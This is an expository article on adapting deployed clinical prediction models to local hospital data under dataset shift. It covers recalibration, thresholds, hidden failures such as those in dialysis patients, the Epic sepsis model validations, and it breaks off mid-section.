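# Local adaptation of deployed models under dataset shift and its effect on detecting failures

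## What local adaptation is and what counts as a local failure

Local adaptation means adjusting a trained prediction model with data from the place where it is used. Suppose a hospital buys a model that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate within two days. The supplier trained it on records from several large teaching hospitals (the source corpus). The buyer has about a thousand past admissions of its own with known outcomes (the local sample), and when staff run the model on them, the predicted risks agree poorly with the outcomes. The staff could change the score that triggers an alarm, correct the scores, continue training the model on their own cases, or discard it and fit a new one. The model as supplied is the unadapted model, and the result of any of these changes is an adapted model.

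Which change makes sense depends on why the predictions are off, and the staff don't know that yet. Their choice can also make it easier or harder to find the patients for whom the model is still wrong.

### Dataset shift

A common reason why a model does worse in a new place is dataset shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ in training and in use:

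$$P_{\text{source}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{local}}(x, y)$$

That covers almost anything that could go wrong with the data, so the literature names some special cases according to which part of the distribution stays fixed. The examples below are close to the health data examples in *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for measuring shift.

- Covariate shift: $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The local patients are older than those in the source corpus, but a patient of a given age with given test results runs the same risk in both places.
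- Prior shift, or label shift: $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Influenza is more common in winter than in summer, but the people who have it show the same symptoms.
- Concept shift: $P(y \mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ stays the same. A new treatment arrives, and patients with the same readings as before now survive more often.

These types of shift are harder to separate than the list suggests. Suppose a certain reading is four times as common in patients with a disease as in patients without it. If 20% of patients have the disease, a patient with that reading has a 50% chance of having it; if 5% do, the chance is about 17%. So under prior shift, too, the same reading indicates a different risk, even though the disease itself hasn't changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate the types by the direction of causation. In card fraud, the customer's behaviour (the input) determines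 whether there is fraud (the outcome), and a change in the inputs alone is covariate shift. In diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so a change in how common the disease is counts as prior shift, and a change in the symptoms it produces counts as concept shift. Even so, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that some cases meet the definitions of both covariate and prior shift, and it adds the condition that $P(x \mid y)$ must also change for a case to count as covariate shift.

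Hospitals can differ in several of these respects at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where both factors of the distribution change together, because they thought it was impossible to solve at the time. Kellis argues more generally in *Dataset Shift*, a lecture on machine learning for healthcare, that finding a model that works on a new population is not a well-posed problem without some assumption about what stays the same. In his worst case, every label flips at the new site, so that each patient has the opposite diagnosis, and the inputs alone would not reveal the change. Labelled local cases rule out such possibilities, but only for the kinds of patient that appear often enough in the sample.

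Shift can also affect only some patients. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists causes of shift that clinicians should look out for, including a switch to a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. After the switch, a detectable level calls for a different interpretation, but patients who never have the test are unaffected.

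### Discrimination and calibration

A model has good discrimination if patients who deteriorate get higher scores than patients who don't. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% should deteriorate.

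Five invented patients are enough to pull the two apart.

| Patient | Deteriorated | Score from model A | Score from model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | no | 3% | 15% |
| 3 | no | 4% | 20% |
| 4 | yes | 7% | 70% |
| 5 | yes | 9% | 85% |

Both models rank every patient who deteriorated above every patient who did not, so both have an AUROC of 1. But model A's average prediction is 5%, while 40% of the patients deteriorated. Five cases prove little about calibration, but if a thousand patients followed the same pattern, model A would predict 50 deteriorations and the hospital would see 400. A ward that calls a doctor whenever the predicted risk reaches 30% would call one for both patients who deteriorated if it used model B, and for none of the five if it used model A.

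*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing all of the model's probabilities by 100 leaves its AUROC unchanged, but doctors who followed the new numbers would advise even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer against advanced surgery. Conversely, a model that gives each of the five patients a risk of 40% is exactly right on average but has an AUROC of 0.5.

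Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction match the overall event rate. Weak calibration adds that the predictions are neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Moderate calibration requires the event rate to match the prediction at each predicted value. Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of inputs, which they call a utopian goal.

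The difference between moderate and strong calibration is important for finding failures. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating and 20 of them do, it is perfectly calibrated at that score. But if 20 of the patients came from nursing homes and 12 of these deteriorated, compared with 8 of the other 80, the true rates were 60% and 10%. The model underestimated the risk for nursing home patients and overestimated it for the others, and the two errors cancelled out.

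### What the hospital can change

The least invasive adaptation changes only the threshold at which staff act on the model's scores. *TRUST* (2026), a paper on breast cancer screening, describes a procedure that keeps the model's weights fixed, chooses the threshold using 20% of the cases from the new site, and tests it once on the remaining 80%.

Recalibration goes a step further and changes the mapping from the score to a probability. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) sets out options of increasing flexibility: no change, a correction of the overall level, a correction of level and spread, and isotonic regression, which fits a free-form curve that may never fall. Some versions need no labelled cases. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), on antibiotic resistance, offers outside hospitals an adjustment that requires only the local frequency of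 resistance. As long as the mapping rises throughout, the patients keep their order and the AUROC does not change. Better discrimination therefore requires changing how much the individual inputs count, as Martin, Mamas and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*.

One way to adapt a regression model to local data is to re-estimate its coefficients. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is to retrain only the last layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a score, so the features stay the same. Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights, so the features can change too. Refitting from scratch keeps nothing of the old model except, perhaps, the choice of inputs.

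| Adaptation | What changes | Access needed besides the local sample | Can the ranking change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving the threshold | The score at which staff act | Scores only | No |
| Recalibration | The mapping from score to probability | Scores only | Not if the mapping rises throughout |
| Retraining the last layer | How much each learned feature counts | Weights of the last layer and the features that feed it | Yes |
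| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | All the weights | Yes |
| Refitting from scratch | The whole model | The source corpus, unless the local sample is large enough alone | Yes |

The adapter's access to the model often determines which methods are possible, before anyone considers the statistics. In their survey *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Fang, Yap and colleagues (2023) separate white-box settings, where the adapter has the model's weights, from black-box settings, where the adapter can only submit cases and receive predictions. They say the original training data usually isn't shared because of privacy, the cost of storing and moving large datasets, and the computation required. A hospital that uses a commercial model through an interface is in the black-box setting, and would ordinarily adjust the threshold or recalibrate the outputs. *Prototypical Distillation and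 Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes methods that go further, by treating the old model's predictions on local cases as noisy labels and refining them. The result may differ from the supplier's model in ways that the supplier never tested.

Methods further down the table also require the hospital to estimate more numbers from the same thousand cases. A threshold takes one, a simple recalibration one or two, and full fine-tuning possibly many millions. *Learning from drops*, a paper on liquid biopsy in cancer research, gives the usual advice that the extent of the change should depend on the kind and size of the deterioration and on how much data there is. If the model still ranks patients as well as before but is poorly calibrated, a light correction is probably enough. If the inputs relate to the outcome differently at the new site, the model may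 need new coefficients or weights.

### Local failures

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for data containing unrecognized subsets of cases that may affect a model's training and performance. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers both solid and subsolid tumours. A model can do badly on the smaller subset while its aggregate accuracy looks fine, because the larger subset dominates the aggregate.

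A local failure is a systematic error that occurs in the deployment distribution but is absent or rare in the source corpus. "Systematic" means that the model errs in the same direction for a recurring kind of case, so more data would confirm the error rather than average it away. Because the source corpus contains few or no examples of the error, even a careful developer had little chance of finding it before delivery. A hospital that deploys the model may also have trouble finding it, since its records may not contain a column that identifies the affected patients. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes this point about medical imaging, where clinically important failures do not always correspond to the recorded metadata.

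Adaptation can affect such a failure in three ways, all illustrated by the following invented case. The supplier left dialysis patients out of the source corpus, and the hospital has a large dialysis unit. Shortly after dialysis, blood values look better than the patient's condition warrants, so the model's scores for these patients are too low. Of the thousand local cases, 100 are dialysis patients. The model assigns each of them a risk of 5%, and 30 deteriorate. It assigns each of the other 900 a risk of 10%, and 90 deteriorate. In total, it predicts 95 deteriorations, and 120 occur.

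The staff compare the totals, notice the shortfall, and recalibrate by multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor, about 1.3. The predicted total is now 120. For the dialysis patients the predicted risk has gone from 5% to 6.4%, which is still nowhere near 30%. For everyone else it has gone from 10%, which was right, to 12.6%. The comparison of totals no longer shows a problem. Adaptation conceals a failure when, as in this case, it leaves the failure in place while the checks in use stop showing it. (A plot of predicted against observed risk would still expose the error, but only because no one else shares the dialysis patients' score. Add a few thousand ordinary patients who also score 6% and the excess would mostly disappear into them.)

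If the staff instead lower the alarm threshold from 10% to 8%, the scores and the gap between 95 and 120 don't change, and the dialysis patients still fall below the threshold. The adaptation preserves the failure because it changes neither the error nor how visible it is.

Adaptation can reveal a local failure when the unadapted model is wrong everywhere but worse in one place. Suppose it underestimated risk by more than half on the dialysis ward and by half on all the other wards. A ward-by-ward comparison would show errors everywhere, and the dialysis ward would not stand out. After recalibration, predictions would match outcomes on the other wards, making the failure on the dialysis ward easy to see.

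Whether a failure counts as concealed therefore depends on the checks as well as the model. After the recalibration, staff can still detect the failure on dialysis patients by comparing wards, but not by comparing totals. Some adaptations will also repair the failure, as fine-tuning on the hundred dialysis cases might, and some will add new errors, as the recalibration did for the other 900 patients.

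### Better performance and findable errors

Adapting a model raises two separate questions: whether it now performs better on local data, and whether anyone can still find the errors that remain. People easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, treat detecting a classifier's wrong predictions as a goal in its own right. Many of the methods they compare attach a confidence score to each prediction, in the hope that wrong predictions will have low confidence. A hypothetical image classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 local images. Eighty have low confidence and go to a radiologist, and 20 are not reviewed. After fine-tuning, the classifier makes only 60 errors, but its confidence is generally higher and only 30 of them reach the radiologist. Accuracy has risen from 90%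 to 94%, but the number of unreviewed errors has risen from 20 to 30. Fernández-Narro and colleagues use "silent failures" for a related situation, in which a system keeps producing predictions without any warning after its statistical assumptions have stopped holding.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), a benchmark of confidence scores, compares different scores on the same classifier wherever possible, so that a better classifier is not mistaken for better failure detection. A hospital that fine-tunes cannot hold the classifier fixed in this way. The classifier and its confidence change together, so the staff have to measure both.

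Confidence scores would probably not help the dialysis patients, since a predicted risk of 6.4% looks like an ordinary low-risk prediction. To find that error, the hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes within groups of similar patients. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that does this using only the inputs, the outcomes and the predictions. In that paper, a "local" error is an error within a set of similar cases, at whatever site. A hospital with access only to the model's scores can therefore search for failures that it cannot repair by fine-tuning. It needs labelled cases that were not used in the adaptation, and the thousand admissions in the example contain only 120 deteriorations to divide between adaptation and the audit.

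## Measuring the unadapted model at the new site and finding the cause of the gap

Before the hospital changes anything, it needs a record of how the supplied model performs on its own patients. Otherwise the staff can't tell later whether the adaptation repaired an error, hid it or created it.

### A baseline from silent running

The staff first freeze the model by saving an exact copy of its weights, the code that prepares its inputs and the supplier's alarm threshold. They then run the copy in silent mode, a term used by Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) in *All models are local*. The model scores current patients, the system stores the scores without acting on them, and the staff later compare the scores with what happened. A silent run uses the inputs available at the time of prediction, even if a blood result is still missing, whereas old records may contain results that arrived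 later. Because nobody acts on the scores, they also cannot alter a patient's outcome by changing the treatment, a problem that a later section covers.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a model without showing its scores to clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. From March to August 2024, the model scored adult patients every 15 minutes and was not changed. It had already been trained on local data, so the results describe an adapted model, but an unadapted one can be run in the same way.

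The staff also set aside a test set before adaptation begins. The simplest way is to split admissions by date, using earlier ones to adapt the model and later ones to test it. This matches how the hospital will use the adapted model, on patients who arrive after those in its training data. Dutta and colleagues trained on encounters from the first five months of 2023 and tested on encounters from 2024.

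Dividing the records by date isn't enough, because some patients come back. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested another sepsis model on 205,005 encounters from 101,584 patients. If a patient has admissions on both sides of the dividing date, an adapted model could do well on the later one because it has learned that patient's peculiarities. The staff could drop returning patients from the test set, but many of them are chronically ill, and this would remove nearly all the dialysis patients. It seems better to keep their later admissions in the test set and remove their earlier ones from the adaptation sample, even though the model then has fewer dialysis patients to learn from.

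### What to report

On the test set, the staff compute the AUROC, the calibration intercept and slope, and the numbers of missed cases and false alarms at the threshold they mean to use. The intercept and slope come from fitting a line to the log odds, where $\hat p$ is the model's predicted probability:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

The slope is the fitted value of $b$. It should be 1, and a value between 0 and 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The intercept is the fitted value of $a$ when $b$ is fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means the model underestimates risk on average.

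In the dialysis example of the previous section, the intercept is about 0.26, the natural logarithm of the factor of 1.3 by which the staff multiplied everyone's odds, and after their correction it is 0. But the slope is about −1.8 both before and after, because the patients with the lower score deteriorated more often. So a hospital that computed the slope would have noticed a problem that the totals no longer showed. (If the other patients' scores were more varied, a hundred dialysis patients would pull the slope down much less.)

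Each of these numbers needs a confidence interval. Suppose the hospital sets aside 500 of its thousand admissions, and 60 of the 500 include a deterioration. If the model flags 36 of the 60, its sensitivity (the share of true cases that it flags) is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 72%. An AUROC of 0.80 on the same admissions would have an interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.87. With this little data, a local AUROC 0.03 below the supplier's figure is weak evidence that the model performs worse at the hospital. Such intervals are usually computed with the bootstrap, which draws cases at random with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times. Dutta and colleagues adjusted their intervals for patients with several encounters, because treating those encounters as independent would usually make the intervals too narrow.

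### Adapting on the only labelled sample

Suppose the hospital skips all this and fine-tunes the model on all thousand admissions. If the new weights overwrite the old ones, the staff can no longer find out which patients the original model got wrong.

If the hospital kept a frozen copy of the original model, it is better off. That model wasn't trained on those thousand cases, so its errors on them are still a fair measure of how it failed. But the adapted model was trained on the outcomes of the same patients. If it now flags the dialysis patients who deteriorated, it may have learned something about dialysis or merely memorized those 30 people. The hospital can't tell which from the thousand cases, so it doesn't know whether the adapted model still fails in the same way.

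Youssef and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on the data collected during the silent phase. A hospital that follows this advice should hold back some of those data or plan a second silent run with the adapted model.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a logistic regression model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Youssef and colleagues, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on data from three health systems.

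*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). At a threshold score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), and about one in eight of these (843) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 183 of the patients it detected had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors learned little from the alerts for most of the others.

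Many hospitals still use this version. Dutta and colleagues report that, by Epic's count, 125 health care organizations were running it in May 2025 and 78 were running its successor. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* in 2026, pooled independent tests of several Epic tools. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the researchers, from Northwell Health, found 22 studies covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. The average AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65, below the confidence interval that Epic had reported. The averages for Epic's readmission and end-of-life care models were also below Epic's reported intervals.

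Results vary widely around the average of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. Dutta and colleagues cite a study for each of these values. The one with 0.83 identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, while the one with 0.47 counted only predictions made before treatment began. Some of the spread therefore comes from what the researchers measured, which hospitals would miss if they read only the average.

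Epic told TechTarget that most of the pooled studies were of its first-generation models, and that four health systems had independently validated its current sepsis model, which has built-in localization. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that validation. Version 2 of the model, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. All four systems did so before switching it on. The researchers then followed 227,091 encounters.

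| Health system | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The ranking is much better than in 2021 and roughly in line with the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic gave the researchers for its own three test sites. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and no one could have seen this from the AUROC.

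Epic advises users to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the hospital counts them as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients were probably so obviously ill that nobody needed an alert. Still, a hospital that reports the model's performance only on the remaining patients will not see these missed cases.

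The four systems also ran version 1 silently alongside version 2. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower than version 2's at every site. The improvement may not be due to local tuning, because version 2 is also a different kind of model, and Epic had changed it to address earlier criticisms, such as the use of antibiotic orders as inputs. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how version 2 performs without fine-tuning, because no site ran it that way. For the same reason, nobody can tell from these data which errors the tuning removed and which it left. The sites could have measured both by running an untuned version 2 silently alongside the tuned one.

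### Sepsis Watch at a second health system

A model can still perform well at a new site. Duke Health built the sepsis model Sepsis Watch for its own emergency departments, and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an early report on its use, left open how well it would work elsewhere. Valan and colleagues tested it on 2020 and 2021 encounters at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, and they concluded that the model was portable with little variation.

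This doesn't show that Sepsis Watch is a better model than Epic's. All four sites were emergency departments, where patients vary widely and are therefore easier to rank by risk. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC of Epic's version 2, for sepsis within eight hours, was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that wanted Sepsis Watch for its wards would learn little from the Summa result, and would have to check calibration separately.

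### Checking the measurement first

When a local figure is lower than the supplier's, the staff should first check that both measure the same thing. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same encounters against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 with the one on which the model was trained, and 0.94 with the one used for hospital quality reporting. A researcher on the 2021 study gave a similar explanation for the gap between its results and Epic's. He said in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by IHPI, a University of Michigan institute, that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and his team had used a different onset and timing.

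The unit of analysis also matters. At Michigan, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 when Wong and colleagues counted each hospital stay once, and 0.75 when they scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that a children's model performed below the vendor's figures under definitions that accounted for the local threshold and alert timing. If the vendor's and hospital's figures differ because they were calculated differently, the model may not need adapting to local data.

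### The argument against reflexive recalibration

If a gap remains, many hospitals would simply correct the probabilities. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) objects to adjusting a model in response to miscalibration without asking what caused it, and calls such adjustments reflexive. In its main example, a model built on hospital A's data predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated and recalibrates it without looking for the cause, which is that the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently.

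| How hospitals evaluate tumours | Better version |
| --- | --- |
| Most do it as A does, and B is unusual | The original, in most places |
| Most do it as B does, and A is unusual | The recalibrated one, in most places |
| Both ways are common | The one that matches the hospital's own pathology |
| A third way is also common | The matching one of three, once someone has made the third |
| A's way is more typical, and B is about to adopt it | The original, even at B |

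The data from hospital B look the same in every row, but in the last row the correction can fail later. Suppose B's pathologists call tumours high-grade more readily than A's, so that 30% of B's high-grade cancers return, compared with 50% at A. B lowers the model's predictions for these patients to 30%. If B then adopts A's grading, 50% of its high-grade cancers will return, but the corrected model will still predict 30%.

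Swaminathan and colleagues count the first row as harmful too, but whether it is depends on who uses the recalibrated model. If only B uses it and B goes on grading as before, B's patients get better predictions. The harm comes only if other hospitals adopt B's version. For a hospital that adapts a model purely for its own use, the last row is the main danger.

Their best real example concerns a calculator for prostate cancer risk. Its developers used data from a research trial whose protocol required staff to record any family history, even a harmless cancer in an elderly uncle. Doctors in ordinary clinics tend to record only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. A recorded family history therefore indicates more risk in a clinic than in the trial, so the model underestimates risk for clinic patients who have one. Raising everyone's predicted risk would correct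 only the average, as with the dialysis patients. A clinic that knows the cause can give family history more weight or start recording it as the trial did. Any clinic with the same recording habits can use the finding without collecting its own data.

A weakness of the table is that most of its causes are explanations researchers offered after finding a gap, and few come with a test. Swaminathan and colleagues also list two other likely reasons why this calculator underestimated risk: surgeons had moved from taking six tissue samples to taking twelve, and pathologists had begun to assign high grades more often. All three explanations are plausible, and a hospital would want to know how much each contributes before changing anything. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that a full investigation is often impractical but argue that partial knowledge still helps. They object to recalibration only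 as a first step.

### What a change in case mix does by itself

A different mix of patients can be enough to produce a gap. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (Van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that the effect depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs.

Prognosis usually means predicting an effect from its causes, such as a later heart attack from age and cholesterol. In this setting, van Amsterdam defines a change in case mix as covariate shift, so the risk for a given kind of patient stays the same. Suppose a model correctly gives one kind of patient a 10% risk and another kind 40%. At a hospital with 500 of each, its AUROC is 0.70. At a specialist centre with 100 low-risk and 900 high-risk patients, its AUROC is 0.56, even though every predicted risk is still correct. The AUROC falls because most pairs of patients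 now have the same score, so the model can't rank one above the other. Recalibration would not help here, and fine-tuning on the same inputs probably wouldn't either.

In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings that the model uses, so a change in case mix is prior shift. The distribution of scores stays the same among people with the disease and among people without it, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the predicted probabilities become wrong, because the same findings indicate a lower risk when the disease is rarer.

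| Task | What changes | AUROC | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prognosis (inputs cause the outcome) | Mix of patients | Can rise or fall | Stays, if perfect before |
| Diagnosis (outcome causes the inputs) | Frequency of the disease | Stays | Changes |

Staff can use the result to judge which changes should worry them. If a prognostic model has a lower AUROC at the new site but is still well calibrated, the patients there may simply be more alike. If it is poorly calibrated, there is probably another cause.

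"Probably" is needed because the result depends on strong assumptions. The prognostic half requires the model to be right for every combination of inputs, a standard called strong calibration that Van Calster and colleagues consider utopian. In the earlier example, nursing home patients with a true risk of 60% and other patients with a true risk of 10% all got a prediction of 20%. At a hospital where half of such patients come from nursing homes, 35% will deteriorate. The relation between inputs and outcome is the same at both hospitals, but the two errors no longer cancel out under the new patient mix. Automatically correcting the prediction from 20% to 35% would make them cancel again without fixing either. The result also requires the source corpus to include every kind of local patient, and it did not include the dialysis patients.

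Van Amsterdam tested the idea on a registry of prediction models for heart disease. The variance of the change in AUROC between the original study and later validations was about 12% as large for diagnostic models as for prognostic ones. This fits the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, and the part of the claim about calibration remains untested because the registry had no calibration figures. Many models also use both causes and effects of the outcome as predictors. For example, a sepsis model uses age, which affects the risk of infection, and fever, which may be an early effect of infection. For such a model, neither AUROC nor calibration necessarily stays the same at a new site.

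Even so, the theory is a reason for some caution about the Epic results. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of the model's first version at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to IHPI's copy of the same article. It may misjudge cancer patients, or patients at those centres may all be at fairly high risk and therefore hard to rank. The AUROC alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a calibration plot for the cancer patients would help.

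### Identifying the type of shift without labels

Outcomes take time to collect, so a hospital may want a first idea of what caused the gap before it has them. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for medical images that needs no local labels. It compares new images with a reference set of up to 2,000 images like those used to validate the model.

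1. Test whether the new images differ from the reference set, either in the model's output scores or in general image features. The features come from a separate neural network that learned to describe images without any diagnostic labels.
2. If they differ, estimate from the model's scores how common the disease is among the new images.
3. Resample the reference set so that the disease is equally common in it, and compare the features again. If the difference has gone, the cause is prior shift.
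4. If the features still differ, there is covariate shift. If the scores differed before the resampling and no longer do, there is prior shift as well.

The method needs to compare both the model's scores and the image features because the two comparisons detect different kinds of shift. Tests on the scores detected a change in the proportion of women among chest X-rays less than 5% of the time, while tests on the features usually detected it. With 500 new images, the method correctly identified prior shift 85% of the time and a change of scanner or site 89% of the time, on average. For mixtures of prior and covariate shift, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

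The researchers created these shifts by resampling existing datasets, so every shift was of a type the method could identify, which a real hospital can't assume. Without labels, the method can't detect concept shift. If radiologists at the new site apply a stricter standard for pneumonia, the images look the same as before, and the method would report no shift. In Swaminathan and colleagues' example, the tumour grade is an input, so a similar method for tabular data might report a change in the meaning of a grade as covariate shift. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new population, since both count as covariate shift. It can still help rule out explanations. If the images clearly differ after the adjustment, a hospital should not correct only for disease frequency, because Roschewitz and colleagues show that such a correction can damage calibration when the shift is of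 another type.

### Whether every site should validate for itself

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that every site should test a model before deployment and again at intervals. They think success on a few outside datasets says little about how a model will do at the next hospital, because researchers tend to pick datasets that are available rather than representative. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. Antibiotic orders, which the first version of Epic's model used, depend as much on a doctor's habits as on the infection. Youssef and colleagues say that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how.

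Swaminathan and colleagues reply that this is not feasible. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and 5,000 separate studies of a sepsis model would cost too much. They also doubt that "local" means anything definite. Patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. What matters in their examples is how a clinic records family history or grades tumours, and a finding about that applies wherever the practice is the same. (Nigam Shah is an author of both papers, so the positions are perhaps less opposed than they sound.)

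The objection about small sites is statistically correct. A unit with 250 admissions a year, 7% of them with sepsis, would see 17 or 18 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 83%. After running the model silently for a year, the unit would hardly know whether it was good or bad. Youssef and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise each year because the model and the patients change, but repetition would narrow the interval only if both stayed the same.

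Knowing the causes of a gap doesn't replace local numbers where a hospital can get them. In the Epic study, some patients had no usable score in the first hour because their blood counts were missing. This happens more often wherever the laboratory is slow, but the share of sepsis cases affected ranged from 10% to 30%, and each site had to count its own. Likewise, Wong and colleagues can suggest reasons why performance varied between sites, but nobody could have worked out from those reasons that Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37.

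A large hospital can therefore do what Youssef and colleagues ask, and should publish the causes it finds. A small hospital could compare its practices with those reports, including how quickly blood counts come back and which definition of sepsis its doctors use. It could also pool its cases with other small hospitals that work the same way. This protects it against failures that someone has already explained. If its dialysis patients are the first on whom a model fails, its best chance of noticing is probably to have a doctor read the records of every patient the silent model missed. With 17 or 18 sepsis cases a year, this would not be much work.

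## Recalibrating the model's output

Once the hospital has a baseline and some idea of what caused the gap, the easiest repair is to move the threshold or recalibrate the scores. A method that estimates more numbers from the local sample can correct more kinds of error, but it also fits more of the chance variation in that sample.

### Moving the threshold

Setting a new threshold requires only that the model rank patients well enough. Staff choose a target, such as catching 60% of deteriorations, and find the score that meets it in the local sample. If the target is a certain number of alarms per day, they don't need outcome data.

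How precisely a threshold can be set to meet a sensitivity target depends on the number of patients who deteriorated, not the number of admissions. With only 60 such patients, the share of deteriorations that the threshold later catches could be ten percentage points above or below the target.

Thresholds also overfit slightly, because a threshold chosen for only just meeting a target has usually met it partly by chance. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) worked with Laya, a model that reads a text, picks one of several options and gives a probability for each. Their 1,065 test items were synthetic, and language models wrote and labelled them. Khan and Misri chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, then tested it on held-out items. Even with recalibrated probabilities, 10.5% of the accepted answers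 were wrong on average, and the error rate was above 10% in all ten random splits of the data.

Some targets are also too easy to meet. *ARMD-Predict*, the study of antibiotic resistance, looked for thresholds above which at least 95% of the bacteria would be susceptible to a given antibiotic. For three of its models, more than 95% of all the samples were susceptible, so a threshold low enough to include every sample would have met the target.

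### Fitting one or two parameters

An intercept update adds the same constant to every patient's log odds:

$$\operatorname{logit} p' = a + \operatorname{logit} p, \qquad \text{where } \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

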